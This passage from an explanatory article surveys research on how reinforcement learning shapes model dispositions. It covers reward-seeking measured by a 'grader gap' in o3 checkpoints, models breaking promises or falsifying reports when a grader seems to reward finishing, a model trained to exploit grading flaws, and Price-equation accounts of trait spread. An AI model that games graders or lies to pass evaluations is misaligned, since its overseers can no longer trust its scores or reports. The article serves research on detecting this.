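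This test favours persistence, because the RL itself rewarded harmless behaviour. It does not show that the documents' influence would survive rewards for misconduct, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting flaws in its reward. RL did weaken the documents' influence in Baines and colleagues' trading-voyage experiment, but the charter there was a narrow workplace rule, while Claude's constitution describes a whole character.

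Anthropic's later assessment was more cautious. In a December 2026 update, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since *Teaching Claude Why* reports the methods that worked best among many attempts. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a score of zero on the blackmail tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

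### When the grader and the developer disagree

An audit in unfamiliar settings may still miss a model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this tendency reward-seeking. The grader could be a reward model in training, the scorer of an evaluation or a monitor during deployment. In one example, researchers asked a model for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

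Models do not always write such reasoning down, and what they write often does not match what they do. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on realistic but invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and the developer preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

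grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the developer prefers them

The rate is how often the model writes comprehensions instead of loops. If the rates were 70 percent and 40 percent, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that already tended to write comprehensions would use them more in both cases, so that habit would largely cancel out in the gap. If the model followed the developer instead, the gap would be negative.

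The choice between a comprehension and a loop is mostly a matter of style, and neither is dishonest or harmful, so the test isolates whose preference the model follows. Højmark and colleagues ran it on several checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise from early to late checkpoints. When the documents described conflicting preferences between other parties, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed much closer to zero. RL had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authorities in general.

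The same change affected honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish its coding task without the tool. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. These beliefs made little difference to the early checkpoint's behaviour but a large difference to the late one's. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave the same result. A late checkpoint could therefore score well on honesty because it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

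The researchers checked the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each version favoured. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Researchers had built in the dispositions used in these checks. In the o3 checkpoints, the researchers built in only the beliefs about what each party preferred, while the growing tendency to follow the grader came from RL.

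Part of this result has a more innocent interpretation. What an automatic grader accepts is often the best available evidence of what the task requires, so a model might follow the grader because it is trying to do the task properly. That explanation is less convincing where the documents stated that users or developers wanted the opposite. The method also cannot show whether a model values reward for its own sake or pursues it to protect some other goal, so the result is not evidence of deceptive alignment, and Wheaton had explicitly excluded models that optimise directly for reward from his argument. The checkpoints came from a single run without safety training, and a released model could behave differently.

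### How a trait can spread by association

RL may also spread a trait that does nothing to earn the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes under selection. If a training step multiplies the probability of each response in proportion to its reward, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

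The covariance is positive when responses with the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose that half of a model's attempts at coding problems include a remark about the grader, and that 60 percent of those attempts succeed, compared with 40 percent of the others. The average reward is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.05, so one step raises the share of attempts with the remark by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50 to 60 percent. The remark need not have helped, since the model may have made it more often when it was already being careful.

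*Trait Hitchhiking* ran a simulation with a small set of possible actions, in which reward depended on each action's quality and the actions had a trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation closely matched the change. Because the correlation was built in, the simulation shows how a trait could spread but not which traits spread in real models.

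The equation applies to a turn of phrase just as it does to a disposition. If correct solutions happen to contain more headings, RL can make headings more common while also improving reasoning. Developers therefore can't conclude from a rising reward that every trait that became more common helped raise it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a broader framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several RL set-ups. The framework would let researchers quantify arguments about misaligned traits that have so far been mostly verbal. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. If there are 100 kinds of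 task, a trick that works in only one of them earns reward in at most 1 percent of episodes, while thinking about what the grader will reward could help in all of them.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* emphasises that how common a trait is at the start also matters. However, a low starting level may only delay the trait's spread. In the example of remarks about the grader, each step multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.5. At that constant rate, a trait that starts in 1 percent of responses appears in most of them after 12 steps, and one that starts in 0.01 percent does so after 23. Real training is less regular, and a trait that never appears in the sampled responses cannot spread this way.

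Variety in training could reduce missing dispositions without preventing wrong ones, which would explain the apparent conflict between the prediction about variety and Kutasov and colleagues' finding that varied safety training improves behaviour. A model that has learned to be honest only in chat will fail in a broad range of tasks, and training can correct those failures, but a model that seeks reward can succeed in all those tasks by working out what each grader rewards. To tell it apart from an honest model, testers need cases where the grader rewards something the model's developers do not want and the model believes that the grader rewards it.
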